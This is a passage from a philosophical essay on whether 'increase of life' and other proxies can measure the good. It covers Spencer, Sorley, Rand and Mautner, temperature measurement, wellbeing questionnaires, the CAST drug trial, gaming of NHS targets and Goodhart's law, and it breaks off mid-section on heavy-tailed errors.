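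5. Simcox describes vitality as the possession of many well-developed faculties in regular and equal exercise. This doesn't settle which faculty should give way when two compete. Her answer is to choose the combination that "harmonises the greatest number of the strongest tendencies".
6. But people's strongest tendencies are the persistent impulses of step 1, which needed an objective standard in the first place.

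Although the theory is about progress, Sorley concluded that the only guidance it gives is to go on behaving as our ancestors did. He summed this up in a mock beatitude, "Blessed is he that continueth where he is".

The step from impulses to an objective standard is sound. A father may want every evening both to stay with his sick child and to go out with his friends. He can't use the persistence of these wishes to decide which to follow.

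The later steps are less secure. A theorist can explain increase of life without referring to a human type, and Simcox herself also described the same good as "abundance and variety of vital power." Someone who does start from a type can define vitality by Boorse's goals of survival and reproduction instead of by people's tendencies. An investigator can then count years lived and descendants without asking what anyone has an impulse to do.

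Sorley would probably have regarded this as another version of adaptation to the environment, which he had already rejected because it leaves no room for progress. He gave a similar reason for not simply counting people's faculties or judging their complexity. Earlier in the chapter, he had found that complexity didn't help answer basic moral questions, and noted that Spencer accepted his own theory as true only "on the average". These are objections to using the measures as moral guides, and don't show that the measures lack a clear meaning. The argument returns to its starting point only because Sorley had already ruled out the other options.

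He may still have been right to rule them out. A writer who defines increase of life by the number of descendants, for example, avoids the circularity but then has to explain why having more descendants is better. Sorley's argument is therefore most damaging to writers who want a biological standard that also agrees with their moral judgements, because they will keep rejecting the measures that could give "life" a definite meaning.

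His circle also differs from a circular definition, because none of its steps defines life with a word like "good" or "desirable". A psychologist could apply Simcox's final formula by finding out what someone most strongly and persistently wants, and which of those wants the person can satisfy together. This would be difficult but possible, and the result would resemble a desire theory of wellbeing that didn't need to mention increase of life.

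### More life or more pleasure?

In *Naturalistic Ethics*, Moore objected that Spencer moved between two standards. At the end of his second chapter, Spencer wrote that conduct "gains ethical sanction" as it becomes more peaceful and cooperative. Moore replied that the chapter had argued only that such conduct is more evolved, and that showing it is better requires a separate argument. Natural selection favours whatever is fittest to survive in its surroundings. Moore pointed out that if the earth gradually cooled, a species that people consider far lower than themselves might outlive them.

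In his third chapter, Spencer argues separately that life is good only if it brings more pleasure than pain. But Moore noticed that Spencer then seems to think more evolved conduct must be better if it produces more life and life is pleasant on balance. If pleasure is the only end, those two conditions aren't enough, as this invented example shows.

| | Units of life | Pleasure per unit | Total pleasure |
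|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 80 | 0.1 | 8 |
| Policy B | 20 | 1 | 20 |

Life is pleasant on balance under both policies, and A produces four times as much of it. A is better by Spencer's two conditions, but a hedonist has to choose B. Moore thought Spencer's reasoning also committed him to preferring the larger of two quantities of life when both gave the same pleasure. If A produced 200 units of life at 0.1 pleasure per unit, its total pleasure would be 20, the same as B's. Anyone who still preferred A would be valuing life for its own sake.

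Two of Spencer's arguments are good evidence that he did not think pleasure matters only as a condition for valuing more life. He compared moralists who value certain kinds of conduct for their own sake to a miser, who starts by wanting money for what it can buy and ends by wanting only the money. He also argued that if cuts and bruises felt pleasant and made people better able to work and enjoy themselves, nobody would regard assault as they do now.

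The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Moore's charge against Spencer misplaced. When the biologist T. H. Huxley accused Spencer of confusing the good with the survival of the fittest, Spencer answered that "fittest" and "best" do not mean the same. According to the entry, Spencer gave up his early proposal to nationalise land because he came to believe it would do more harm than good, not because he had found a mistake in deriving it from his principle of equal freedom. In 1907 a German-language study by A. G. Sinclair concluded that Spencer was "an evolutionary hedonist and not an ethical evolutionist".

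Moore himself came close to agreeing when he wrote in *Naturalistic Ethics* that Spencer's main view seemed to be that pleasure is the sole good and that the direction of evolution is the best guide to getting more of it. He added that this would be a valuable discovery if Spencer could show that pleasure always increases in proportion to evolution. The fairest reading is that Spencer was a hedonist who used increase of life as a criterion and sometimes wrote carelessly about how it related to pleasure.

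On this reading, the example of the two policies shows how Spencer's criterion could mislead, rather than that he had two ends. Total pleasure is the quantity of life multiplied by the average pleasure per unit, so more life brings more pleasure unless the average falls by at least as large a factor as the quantity rises. Policy A has four times as much life as B but a tenth of the average pleasure, so someone who chose A because it has more life would get less than half the pleasure.

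Stephen held that what gives pleasure tends to coincide with what preserves life. At most, this explains why useful actions tend to be pleasant. It doesn't show that adding more life, or more activity, adds pleasure in proportion. Sorley looked for evidence that it does and found that life and pleasure don't always increase together. In a modern example, chicken farming has greatly increased the number of chickens alive at any time, but many of them live in conditions that few people would expect them to enjoy.

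Spencer wanted more than a correlation; he hoped to deduce rules of conduct from the laws of life. In a passage quoted in Liberty Fund's *Spencer on Utilitarianism*, he compared this method to calculating the path of a cannon shot from the laws of motion and air resistance. Sidgwick objected that there was no general science of the causes of pleasure and pain from which to deduce anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mill wrote to Spencer that he too wanted the widest possible principles, but could not accept that they were necessary or that the practical conclusions held without exception.

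Increase of life still has some use under Mill's more modest position. Researchers could survey people who can answer questions to learn which kinds of activity go along with happiness, then look for the same activities in people who can't, such as patients with advanced dementia. Because this requires measuring happiness first, increase of life could supplement that measurement but not replace it.

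### Rand and survival "qua man"

Spencer's criterion depends on showing that life is worth living. The Russian-born American novelist Ayn Rand (1905–82), whose philosophy is called Objectivism, tried to avoid this step by arguing that nothing could have value without life. A living thing must act in certain ways or die, so it can gain or lose by what it does. Rand imagined an immortal robot that nothing could damage, and argued that it could have no values because no outcome would be better or worse for it. She concluded that life makes values possible and is therefore the standard for judging them.

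According to Conjectures and Refutations' *Criticism of Nozick on Objectivism* (2015), Nozick asked in a 1971 paper whether someone could program a machine to value states of affairs that don't affect it. Suppose the indestructible robot spends its time repairing an ancient temple and searches for new materials whenever the old ones fail. It seems to value the temple, though it will survive whether or not the temple does. A defender of Rand could reply that the robot only carries out its programmers' wishes. But the defender would then have to explain why being programmed matters, since evolution also gave animals goals they didn't choose.

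Check Your Premises, a blog about Rand's philosophy, reproduces a passage from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ayn Rand* that discusses two objections. Nozick argues that the robot example begs the question by assuming that nothing can harm a non-living thing. Real robots can break down, sometimes because they work badly. The second objection is that a person could agree that only living things have values and still regard her own survival as a means, for example to a life devoted to the glory of God.

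The objection that survival is only a means is harder to answer. A violinist needs a violin to play, but she doesn't necessarily play for the violin's sake. Likewise, a person must be alive to value anything, but she may value her children or her work more than her life, and she can risk death for them without making a mistake in logic.

Michael Huemer's *Critique of "The Objectivist Ethics"* reconstructs the rest of Rand's argument. She claims that only a living thing's own life is valuable for its own sake, and infers that everyone should do whatever promotes his own life. This inference requires an unstated premise that people should always promote what is valuable for themselves. She then adds that a person can live only if he is rational, and concludes that everyone should be completely rational. Huemer finds eight fatal flaws in the argument. One is that Rand begins by assuming that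 things can be valuable only *for* someone, which believers in absolute value deny. Moore, who thought a beautiful world would be good even if nobody saw it, would have rejected this assumption.

Rand's defenders reject some of these criticisms. Conjectures and Refutations argues that Nozick was wrong to demand a proof, since nobody can prove any position. Nozick had allowed that he might have missed a way to make the argument work, and invited others to supply it. An Objectivist accepted the invitation in a long letter on Check Your Premises and traced the dispute to a disagreement about what a philosophical demonstration is. But a lower standard of proof doesn't remove the violinist's difficulty, because the fact that people need to be alive to pursue other things isn't even a good reason to treat life as the ultimate value.

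Rand's standard was what is required for "man's survival qua man", meaning survival as a human being. Her readers have long disagreed about whether this means staying alive or living well. If it means staying alive, an official could measure it in years, but Rand's claim that only rational people survive would be false, because many unreasonable people live to be ninety.

Suppose a man in a dictatorship lives comfortably by informing on his neighbours, while a dissident who refuses to lie dies in prison at forty. If plain survival is the standard, the informer chose better. An Objectivist can say that the informer did not survive *qua man*, because he lived off other people instead of by his own productive work. Most people would prefer this verdict, but it depends on a view about which ways of living are worthy of a human being. Stephen faced the same choice between preserving a society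 and preserving a desirable one.

Objectivists deny that the longer phrase adds a value judgement. They argue that other animals automatically do what they need to survive, while human beings have to discover it by thinking, so living by reason is how human beings survive. This is roughly true of the species, but it isn't an objection to the informer, who may have thought carefully about how to stay alive. If everyone informed and nobody farmed, everyone would starve, but Rand's argument is about what each person should do to promote *his own* life, and the informer only needs enough other people to keep farming.

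### Kilograms of life

The chemist Michael Mautner has proposed a measure of life that avoids these disputes about meaning. In *Life-Centered Ethics, and the Human Future in Space*, he argues that because humans belong to life, their purpose is to safeguard and propagate it. He uses "biotic ethics" for the view that the basic patterns of gene and protein life are valuable, and "panbiotic ethics" for the view that people should always try to expand life, including into space.

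In *Life in the Cosmological Future*, Mautner (2005) measures the amount of life by multiplying the mass of living things by how long they live. A one-kilogram plant adds one kilogram-year each year. A 50-kilogram person who lives for 100 years adds 5,000 kilogram-years.

This is a far better measurement than Spencer's. Anyone can check it by measuring weight and time, zero means no life at all, and the totals for different species can be added together. It can also be used to rank the oyster and the cuttlefish. If the oyster weighs 0.1 kilograms and the cuttlefish weighs 2, the oyster's 20 years amount to 2 kilogram-years and the cuttlefish's 2 years to 4. But the cuttlefish scores higher only because it is heavier, and an animal of the same weight and lifespan that slept all day would score just as well.

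The measure is also definite enough for an engineer to use. *Astroecology and the future of life* (Mautner, 2014) reports experiments in which material from meteorites supported bacteria, algae, plants and newly hatched shrimp, and was about as fertile as farm soil. By measuring the nutrients that living things can absorb from such material, researchers can estimate how much life the asteroids could support and for how long.

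But in kilogram-years, all living matter counts equally. A tank that holds 50 kilograms of bacteria for a century contains as much life as a person who lives to 100, and a five-tonne tree reaches the same total in one year. Someone who gains 10 kilograms and keeps them on adds 10 kilogram-years every year, so overeating would be morally good as long as it didn't shorten his life too much.

Suppose settlers could use an asteroid's nutrients to support either 1,000 people weighing 50 kilograms each, along with 50,000 kilograms of crops, or 400,000 kilograms of bacteria. The people and crops total 100,000 kilograms of living matter, so if both options lasted equally long, the rule would favour the bacteria by four to one.

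A defender of panbiotic ethics might accept this. It isn't absurd to think that bacteria have some value, or that a universe containing only bacteria would be better than one with no life. But to prefer the bacteria here, she must also believe that a kilogram of bacteria is worth as much as a kilogram of human being. Mautner's claim that people belong to life doesn't support this. People also have mass, but it doesn't follow that their purpose is to increase the mass of the universe.

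In the abstract of his 2009 paper, Mautner asks whether people should expand all life or only intelligent life. His 2005 paper also mentions that the same human lifetime could count as 100 human-years. This unit would rule out the bacteria, but an engineer who adopted it would be valuing something that humans have and bacteria lack, such as consciousness or intelligence, and would no longer be treating life as the end.

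She could instead keep kilogram-years and multiply them by a weight for each kind of organism, as the QALY does for states of health. If human beings have a weight of 1 and crops and bacteria each have 0.1, the settlement scores 55,000 a year and the bacteria score 40,000, so she should send the people. If crops and bacteria each have 0.2, the settlement scores 60,000 and the bacteria score 80,000, so she should send the bacteria. She can't find the right weights by measuring mass. Nor can she survey bacteria, as researchers survey people for the QALY, about how many years of life they would give up for a better state.

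## Whether circular definitions rule out measurement

Anyone who counts a kilogram of human being for more than a kilogram of bacteria, or who measures "complete" life or "desirable" feeling, has already judged what is valuable. If people must know what is good before they can measure a proxy for it, the proxy seems unable to help them learn what is good. But scientists once had a similar problem with temperature. They measured it for some two centuries before they could define it properly, and the early measurements helped them reach the definition.

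### How scientists came to measure temperature

People can't see temperature, so they infer it from the height of a column of mercury. To do this they need to know how mercury expands as it gets hotter, but they can't find that out without already knowing the temperature. The philosopher Hasok Chang describes this problem in his 2004 book *Inventing Temperature*. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the book, shows how much the choice of fluid mattered by comparing three thermometers that all read 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one reads 26.

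People first judged temperature by touch. Things that feel hotter usually make a fluid expand more, which gave people a reason to trust the *thermoscope*, an instrument that shows which of two things is hotter but not by how much. They could then use the thermoscope to correct their senses. If someone moves one hand from hot water and the other from cold water into the same lukewarm water, it feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. A thermoscope gives the same reading throughout the lukewarm water, and people trust the thermoscope over their hands. Chang holds that a new standard must broadly agree with the old one but may correct it in particular cases.

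To add a numerical scale, experimenters needed events that always happen at the same temperature. Early candidates in the NYU notes include melting butter and the heat of blood. Boiling water was better, but its temperature also varied. Jean-André De Luc, who published his research in 1772, spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the air, and found it didn't boil until about 112°C. Henry Cavendish recommended putting the thermometer in the steam, which had a steadier temperature.

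De Luc also tried to find the best thermometer fluid by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions and calculating the temperature of the mixture. Mercury came closest to his calculations, but he had assumed that every degree of warming takes the same amount of heat, and John Dalton denied this. In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault found a test that required almost no theory. If a type of thermometer shows the true temperature, all thermometers of that type must at least agree. Mercury thermometers failed this test. When an air thermometer read 350°C, two mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass read 354°C and 360.5°C. Air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within about 0.3 degrees of each other up to 340°C.

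Regnault had not proved that air expands evenly, only that air thermometers were more consistent than mercury ones. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, went further by defining temperature without mentioning any particular substance. His 1854 definition uses an ideal heat engine, which takes in heat *Q*₁ from a body at temperature *T*₁ and gives out heat *Q*₂ to a colder body at *T*₂:

*T*₁ / *T*₂ = *Q*₁ / *Q*₂.

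If the engine takes in 400 units of heat and gives out 300, the hotter body's temperature is 4/3 of the colder one's. Nobody can build this engine, because it would have to run without friction. Thomson and James Joule instead measured how much real gases cool when they flow through a narrow opening, which an ideal gas would not do. From this they calculated that an air thermometer differs from the absolute scale by about 0.4 degrees at 300°C.

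The calculation looks circular because the correction depends on the absolute temperature, which the scientist is trying to find. In 1887 Hugh Callendar and Henri Le Chatelier used the air thermometer's reading as a first approximation, then recalibrated the thermometer with the result. A simplified example shows why this can work. Suppose a thermometer reads 300, which is too high by a thousandth of the true temperature. A thousandth of 300 is 0.3, so the first estimate is 299.7. A thousandth of 299.7 is 0.2997, so the second estimate is 299.7003, and the third differs from it by less than a millionth of a degree. But if the error were twice the true temperature, the same procedure would give −300, then 900, and the estimates would keep getting worse.

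Circular reasoning can therefore improve a measurement if the corrections get smaller, and according to the NYU notes, scientists have to check this for each gas. Sorley's circle is worse because it leads a theorist back to the same conflicting impulses without correcting any of them.

### Validating a questionnaire

In *Well-Being Coherentism*, Hersch proposes that researchers study wellbeing the way scientists studied temperature. He complains that philosophers usually defend a theory of wellbeing without considering how to measure it, while social scientists develop measures without settling how they relate to wellbeing. He wants each group to use the other's work to correct its own. Nicole Hassoun objects that researchers who don't start from a well-justified theory may choose poor proxies. Hersch replies that people can find faults in a proxy without a complete theory. They can see,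 for instance, that a country's average income doesn't show how its poorest people are doing.

Kahneman and his colleagues have already made this kind of correction to people's memories of pain, using the ratings those people gave while they felt it.

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes *construct validation*, a general procedure psychologists use to check their measures. A researcher starts with a theory of how an attribute relates to other things, and accepts a test if people's scores relate to those things as the theory predicts. If the theory predicts that anxious people sleep badly, but people with high scores on an anxiety test sleep well, something is wrong with the test or the theory, and the researcher has to work out which.

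Ed Diener and colleagues used this approach in 1985 for the Satisfaction with Life Scale, a five-item questionnaire. They found that answers to the items tended to rise and fall together, with a single underlying factor accounting for 66% of the variation. Replication Index's *Construct Validity of the Satisfaction with Life Scale* reports correlations of 0.62 to 0.68 between the scale and two single-question measures. Among 53 elderly people in Illinois, scores had a correlation of 0.43 with interview ratings of how active they were and how much they directed their own learning. Psychologists consider this adequate, although the interview ratings account for less than a fifth of the variation in scores.

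Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, argues that nobody knows how valid many popular measures are, because few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to test a whole network of predictions.

### What the statistics leave out

Alexandrova and Haybron (2016), in *Is Construct Validation Valid?*, accept the logic of construct validation and compare it to Chang's account of temperature. They object that in practice researchers rely on correlations and neglect the question of what matters for wellbeing. Almost all the things people associate with a good life correlate with one another, so two measures can pass the usual tests even when they are based on different views of what is most important.

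They give a real example from a worldwide survey. People's evaluations of their lives were more closely related to material prosperity, while their feelings were more closely related to being treated with respect, having friends to count on and choosing how to spend their time. Some researchers preferred life evaluations because these respond more to things like income and good government. But a hedonist could conclude from the same results that income matters less to wellbeing than people think. More correlations won't settle this disagreement, because the two sides disagree about which correlations a good measure should have.

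Alexandrova and Haybron also criticise the Positive and Negative Affect Scale, on which people rate how well 20 mood words describe them. The list includes "alert" and "attentive" but not joy, sadness or serenity. Its designers started with a long list of English mood words and dropped those that made little difference to the statistics. Alexandrova and Haybron want researchers to defend a measure's *normative validity* as well, by showing that it reflects what makes the thing it measures important.

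Their proposal is partly circular. A researcher who replaces "attentive" with "joyful" because joy matters more is using a view about what is good to construct her measure. But she only has to make that judgement once, when she designs the questionnaire.

### A measure for each purpose

In *A Philosophy for the Science of Well-Being* (2017), Alexandrova argues that researchers don't need a single theory of wellbeing for everyone. Besser, in a review of the same title, describes Alexandrova's example of Masha, a pregnant woman who slips on an icy pavement. A passing stranger who asks how she is wants to know whether she is hurt. A close friend who asks this over dinner wants to know how she is coping with an insecure job, and a social worker wants to know whether she can support a child.

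Alexandrova therefore recommends separate theories for particular groups and situations, such as young children or people caring for an ill spouse. She argues that researchers who study children make assumptions that rule out hedonism and desire theories of children's well-being. For example, a toddler may be content and have everything he wants, but few paediatricians would say he was doing well if he wasn't learning to speak. A measure for carers might cover sleep, loneliness and time off from caring.

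Alexandrova's clearest case, in The Brains Blog's *Is Well-being a Number?*, is unaccompanied refugee children in a European winter. They are all different, but they generally need safety, food and care, and a child without these is doing very badly. In *Is Well-being Measurable after All?*, she also argues that Hausman's doubts about measuring wellbeing rely on too demanding a conception of it.

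These measures still depend on value judgements. Alexandrova calls a claim such as "long commutes lower wellbeing" a *mixed claim*, because it is about causes or correlations but presupposes a view about what wellbeing is. She thinks researchers who make such claims should state their value assumptions, check whether anyone disputes them and, if so, consult the people concerned.

This procedure makes the assumptions easier to challenge, but it doesn't guarantee that they are right. If American psychiatrists had asked the public in 1960 whether homosexuality was harmful, most people would probably have said yes. Consulting gay people would have been better, but someone has to decide who counts as concerned. Besser has a different worry, which is that if hedonism is wrong about children's wellbeing, this seems to be a reason to doubt hedonism in general, yet Alexandrova tries to stay neutral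 about the general theory. In *Capabilitarian Well-Being and the Limits of Contextualism*, Gavran Miloš (2026) rejects both the separate theories and the reliance on procedure. She proposes a general framework based on the capability approach, which concerns what people are able to do and be.

Separate measures also don't help a minister divide her budget between children and carers. When a reader of Daily Nous' *Philosophy of Well-Being* raised such a choice, Alexandrova answered that it would require a new, more general concept, justified on political and practical grounds. Hersch suggests that this general measure could be fairly crude, since officials would use it only to compare whole groups. But even a crude measure has to set how much a child's progress in speaking counts relative to a carer's lost sleep, and neither specialised measure does that.

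### Where the comparison with temperature fails

Hersch admits that his approach may fail. Regnault's could have failed too, either because no type of thermometer gave consistent readings or because several types were each consistent but disagreed with one another. In the second case, his test would not have told him which type to use.

Wellbeing research may be in that second position. People's answers to different questions about life satisfaction agree fairly well, and researchers can also make their measures of mood more consistent. But the woman who left her job to care for her dying father became more satisfied with her life while her mood got worse. Her two scores may both be accurate, whereas two thermometers that give different temperatures for the same bath can't both be right. Even with better questionnaires, a hedonist and a desire theorist would still disagree about which score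 shows how well her life is going.

Temperature also has a place in physical laws, which gave Thomson a reason to prefer one scale to the others. Nobody has found comparable laws of wellbeing. Even if psychologists discovered a quantity that predicted people's behaviour very accurately, they would still have to ask whether it was worth increasing, a question physicists didn't need to answer about temperature.

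The comparison works best when people agree about what they want to measure and disagree only about the instrument. This is roughly true of short episodes of physical pain. It is also true of one part of the dispute over happiness scales, whether people treat the steps between answers as equal, because that question is about how people use the scale. For wellbeing as a whole, researchers may keep correcting their measures for a long time without ever agreeing on one.

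### When the proxies agree

Officials may not need a single measure for every decision. In the eighteenth century, Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank, but his critics preferred other methods. According to the NYU notes, Chang thinks each of the critics' methods was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that their main strength was that they agreed with one another. Pleasure, health and life satisfaction are imperfect proxies for the good, but they too may agree about a particular choice.

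Suppose an official must make two choices, each between policies that cost the same. The figures are invented and show the effects on 1,000 people over a year. The pleasure column gives the change in average mood, on a scale from 0 to 10, multiplied by the number of people.

| | Pleasure | Health (QALYs) | Life satisfaction (WELLBYs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First choice** | | | |
| Therapy for depression | +900 | +150 | +700 |
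| Vitamins for healthy adults | +20 | +5 | +10 |
| **Second choice** | | | |
| Paid leave to nurse a dying parent | −300 | −20 | +500 |
| Hospice places for dying parents | +200 | +10 | +100 |

Therapy does better than vitamins on all three measures, so it has the higher total however the official weights them, as long as no weight is negative and at least one is positive. She can choose therapy without deciding whether hedonists or desire theorists are right.

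The second choice is harder because the hospice places score better on pleasure and health, while paid leave scores better on life satisfaction. If she ignores health, paid leave is better only if a point of life satisfaction is worth more than 1.25 points of mood. She can't find out how much mood a point of satisfaction is worth by measuring either one more accurately.

Agreement is also weaker evidence when the measures share a flaw. All three depend partly on self-reports, so people who have learned to play down their problems may score well on all of them. And agreement about which policy is better doesn't show how much better it is, which the official needs to know if therapy costs twice as much as the vitamins.

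How often the proxies agree will depend on the choices officials face. Hersch argues in *The Narrowed Domain of Disagreement for Well-Being Policy* that public policy leaves less room for disagreement about wellbeing than life in general does. For instance, few budgets depend on whether anyone should enter an experience machine. But he also argues, in *No Theory-Free Lunches in Well-Being Policy*, that attempts to stay neutral between theories of wellbeing either give no useful guidance, rely on a theory anyway or aren't accounts of wellbeing. The official relied on some view of what matters when she chose her three proxies. Someone who thinks knowledge is good in itself would want to add a measure of it. Therapy would probably still do better than vitamins, but it might not do better than evening classes on every measure, and the official would then have to decide how much weight to give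 knowledge.

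## What happens to a proxy when people act on it

Several proxies may favour the same policy, but the evidence for them usually comes from a time when nobody was trying to raise them. A high thermometer reading is a reliable sign of fever, but dipping the thermometer in cold water does not lower the fever. The clearest evidence that acting on a reliable proxy can do harm comes from medicine, where doctors can count the outcome they care about and compare it with the proxy.

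### Fewer extra heartbeats, more deaths

A *surrogate endpoint* is a laboratory or clinical sign that researchers measure in a medical trial in place of the outcome that matters to patients. For example, a trial that measures blood pressure can be smaller and shorter than one that counts strokes.

After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats that begin in the ventricles, the heart's lower chambers. Patients with many of these beats are more likely to die suddenly, and doctors had drugs that suppressed the beats. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes CAST, a trial designed to test whether suppressing the beats would help patients survive.

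Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, reports that 27 clinical centres began enrolling patients in June 1987. Doctors first gave each patient a drug openly and kept only those who responded. They then randomised these patients to a drug or a placebo, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew which. The treatment had therefore already succeeded, as measured by the proxy, in every patient they randomised.

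In April 1989 the researchers stopped two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients taking them were dying. Journal Watch (1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). The drugs were supposed to prevent deaths from irregular heart rhythms, but 43 patients on the drugs died this way, compared with 16 on placebo. The researchers kept testing the third drug, moricizine, until August 1991, when they stopped that part of the trial too because of excess deaths.

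The extra beats may have been a sign of a damaged heart rather than a cause of death, in which case suppressing them would leave the damage untouched. This would explain why the drugs didn't help, but not why they killed people. The drugs must also have done harm that doctors could not detect by counting extra beats.

### Prentice's condition

In the same month that the researchers stopped the two drugs, the statistician Ross Prentice published a strict definition of a surrogate. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, accepts a sign as a surrogate only if a valid test of whether treatments differ in their effect on the sign is also a valid test of whether they differ in their effect on the true outcome. To satisfy this, he requires that

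λ(*t* | *S*, *x*) = λ(*t* | *S*),

where λ is the rate at which the outcome occurs at time *t*, *S* is the patient's history on the surrogate up to then, and *x* is her treatment. Once a doctor knows the surrogate history, learning which treatment the patient had must tell him nothing more about her risk. The surrogate must also help to predict the outcome.

In CAST, this would mean that two patients with the same record of extra beats had the same risk of death, whether they took a drug or a placebo. If that had been true, and extra beats raised the risk, the drugs would have reduced deaths. A correlation between extra beats and deaths among untreated patients couldn't show that the condition held, because those patients hadn't been exposed to the drugs' other effects.

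Whether a sign meets the condition also depends on which treatments the researchers are comparing. Prentice thought blood pressure might serve as a surrogate for heart disease when comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not when comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. He also discussed judging breast cancer screening by the number of women who develop advanced cancer, without waiting to count deaths. "Advanced" must then cover nearly every cancer likely to kill, since screening could otherwise change the death rate among women outside the category. The category must also be narrow enough that the screened and unscreened women in it are equally likely to die, and a definition that meets one requirement may easily fail the other.

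To check the condition, researchers need data on both the surrogate and the true outcome, and usually some biological reasoning, so the check takes much of the time and money that the surrogate was meant to save. Prentice hoped that a surrogate that passed for one screening programme could also serve for similar ones, but he was "somewhat pessimistic" about the whole idea. He cited a large American trial that produced important differences in blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol between two groups without the expected difference in deaths from heart disease. Molenberghs and colleagues (2002) add that his criteria are hard to verify and match his definition exactly only when the endpoints are yes-or-no events.

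Suppose a government uses life satisfaction as a proxy for wellbeing. The proxy meets Prentice's standard only if two people with the same score are equally well off, however the government raised their scores. One policy might raise scores by treating back pain and another by persuading people to expect less from life. Someone who thinks only the first policy makes people better off will say the proxy fails. But the government can't count wellbeing as cardiologists count deaths, so to test the proxy it has to judge some people's wellbeing by other means.

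### Targets for English hospitals

In CAST, the proxy failed without anyone falsifying data. People who know they will be judged by a measure can also change the figures, or neglect whatever the figures leave out. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes how this happened in the English health service. From 2001 the government gave each NHS organisation a star rating that combined about 50 kinds of targets into a single score. It published the ratings, and managers with poor results risked losing their jobs.

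Reported performance improved. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in accident and emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004. By March 2003 almost nobody in England had been waiting over a year for planned hospital admission. In the parts of the UK without star ratings, the share of those waiting who had waited that long was 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland.

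Some of the improvement was false. Ambulances were supposed to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and inspectors found evidence that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" longer times to less than eight. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident they could see them within four hours of letting them in. Others met a target for finding emergency patients a bed by putting trolleys in hallways and counting them as beds.

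In the worst case that Bevan and Hood report, a large hospital met its target for new eye patients without falsifying any figures, by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Over two years, 25 patients lost their sight as a result, and the true number is probably higher.

Bevan and Hood conclude that nobody knows how much of the improvement was genuine, but their figures on emergency departments allow a rough guess. Officially, the share of patients who spent less than four hours there rose from 77% in 2002 to 96% in 2004/05. In patient surveys, it rose from 69% in 2002/03 to 77% in 2004/05. The periods don't match exactly and patients may misremember, but waits seem to have got shorter, by perhaps half as much as the official figures suggested.

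### Happiness as a government target

*The Use of Happiness Research for Public Policy* (Frey and Stutzer, 2011) warns that governments would manipulate a national happiness index. Officials could change the weights of its parts, leave out prisoners or the mentally ill, or invent a new index when the old one showed poor results. Survey respondents would also have reasons to mislead. If unhappy regions received more money, residents could attract it by claiming to be miserable.

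The evidence for this comes from other statistics. In the 1980s the British government based its headline unemployment figure on the number of people claiming benefits, so each restriction on benefits also lowered official unemployment. Frey and Stutzer quote a finding that all but one of the many changes to the count lowered the unemployment figure.

Frey and Gallus (2013) go further in *Subjective Well-Being and Policy*, claiming that nobody can trust a happiness index once it becomes a policy goal. This seems too strong. One respondent among thousands barely affects a regional average, so she has little reason to lie unless a local campaign organises everyone to do so. Governments pose a greater risk, because officials can choose the questions, who answers them and how the results are combined.

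### Goodhart's law and its mechanisms

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote of monetary policy that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Goodhart's law* is now better known in a simpler version, quoted in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024): "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Neither version explains why this happens, but *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms.

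| Mechanism | Why the proxy fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | A very high score is partly error | The best wine at one tasting usually does less well at the next |
| Extremal | The proxy goes with the good only within the usual range | Busy people may be happier than idle ones, but not if they fill every waking minute |
| Causal | The proxy goes with the good, but raising it doesn't produce the good | CAST |
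| Adversarial | Other people exploit the proxy for their own ends | Ambulance trusts alter their response times |

These mechanisms call for different precautions. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes regressional failures as the easiest to deal with, since anyone who knows the typical size of the errors can allow for them. Extremal failures are harder to foresee, because the proxy may work well until someone pushes it beyond the observed range.

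### Choosing the best of a hundred

The regressional mechanism is mild, and its effect can be calculated exactly. Suppose a minister must choose one of 100 programmes whose true values follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. She can't see these values, only a score for each programme, which is its true value plus an independent error that follows the same bell curve. She picks the programme with the highest score.

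1. The standard deviation of the scores is √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41.
2. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score is about 2.5 × 1.41 ≈ 3.5.
3. Value and error vary by the same amount, so on average each contributes half of the winning score. The expected value of the chosen programme is about 1.8.
4. If the minister could see the values themselves, she would choose a programme worth about 2.5.

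She will be disappointed when a programme that scored 3.5 turns out to be worth 1.8. She has still done much better than if she had chosen at random, which would yield 0 on average, and no other way of using the scores would do better. Searching more widely also helps. With 10,000 programmes, the winning score would be about 5.4 and the expected value about 2.7.

She can correct for the error by halving every score. This doesn't change which new programme scores highest, but it could change her decision if she already runs a programme that she knows is worth 2. A score of 3.5 seems to justify replacing it, but the new programme's expected value is only 1.8.

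More generally, *Photons = Tokens* (2026) shows for the same kind of model that the share of a gain in score that is real equals the square of the correlation between score and value. Here the correlation is 0.71, so about half the gain is real. By this formula, searching harder keeps increasing the real gain, though more slowly than the score, even though the paper concludes that only better proxies help.

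### When errors are wild

This reassuring result depends on the errors following a bell curve, in which very large errors hardly ever occur. If the errors have a *heavy tail*, a few of them are enormous.

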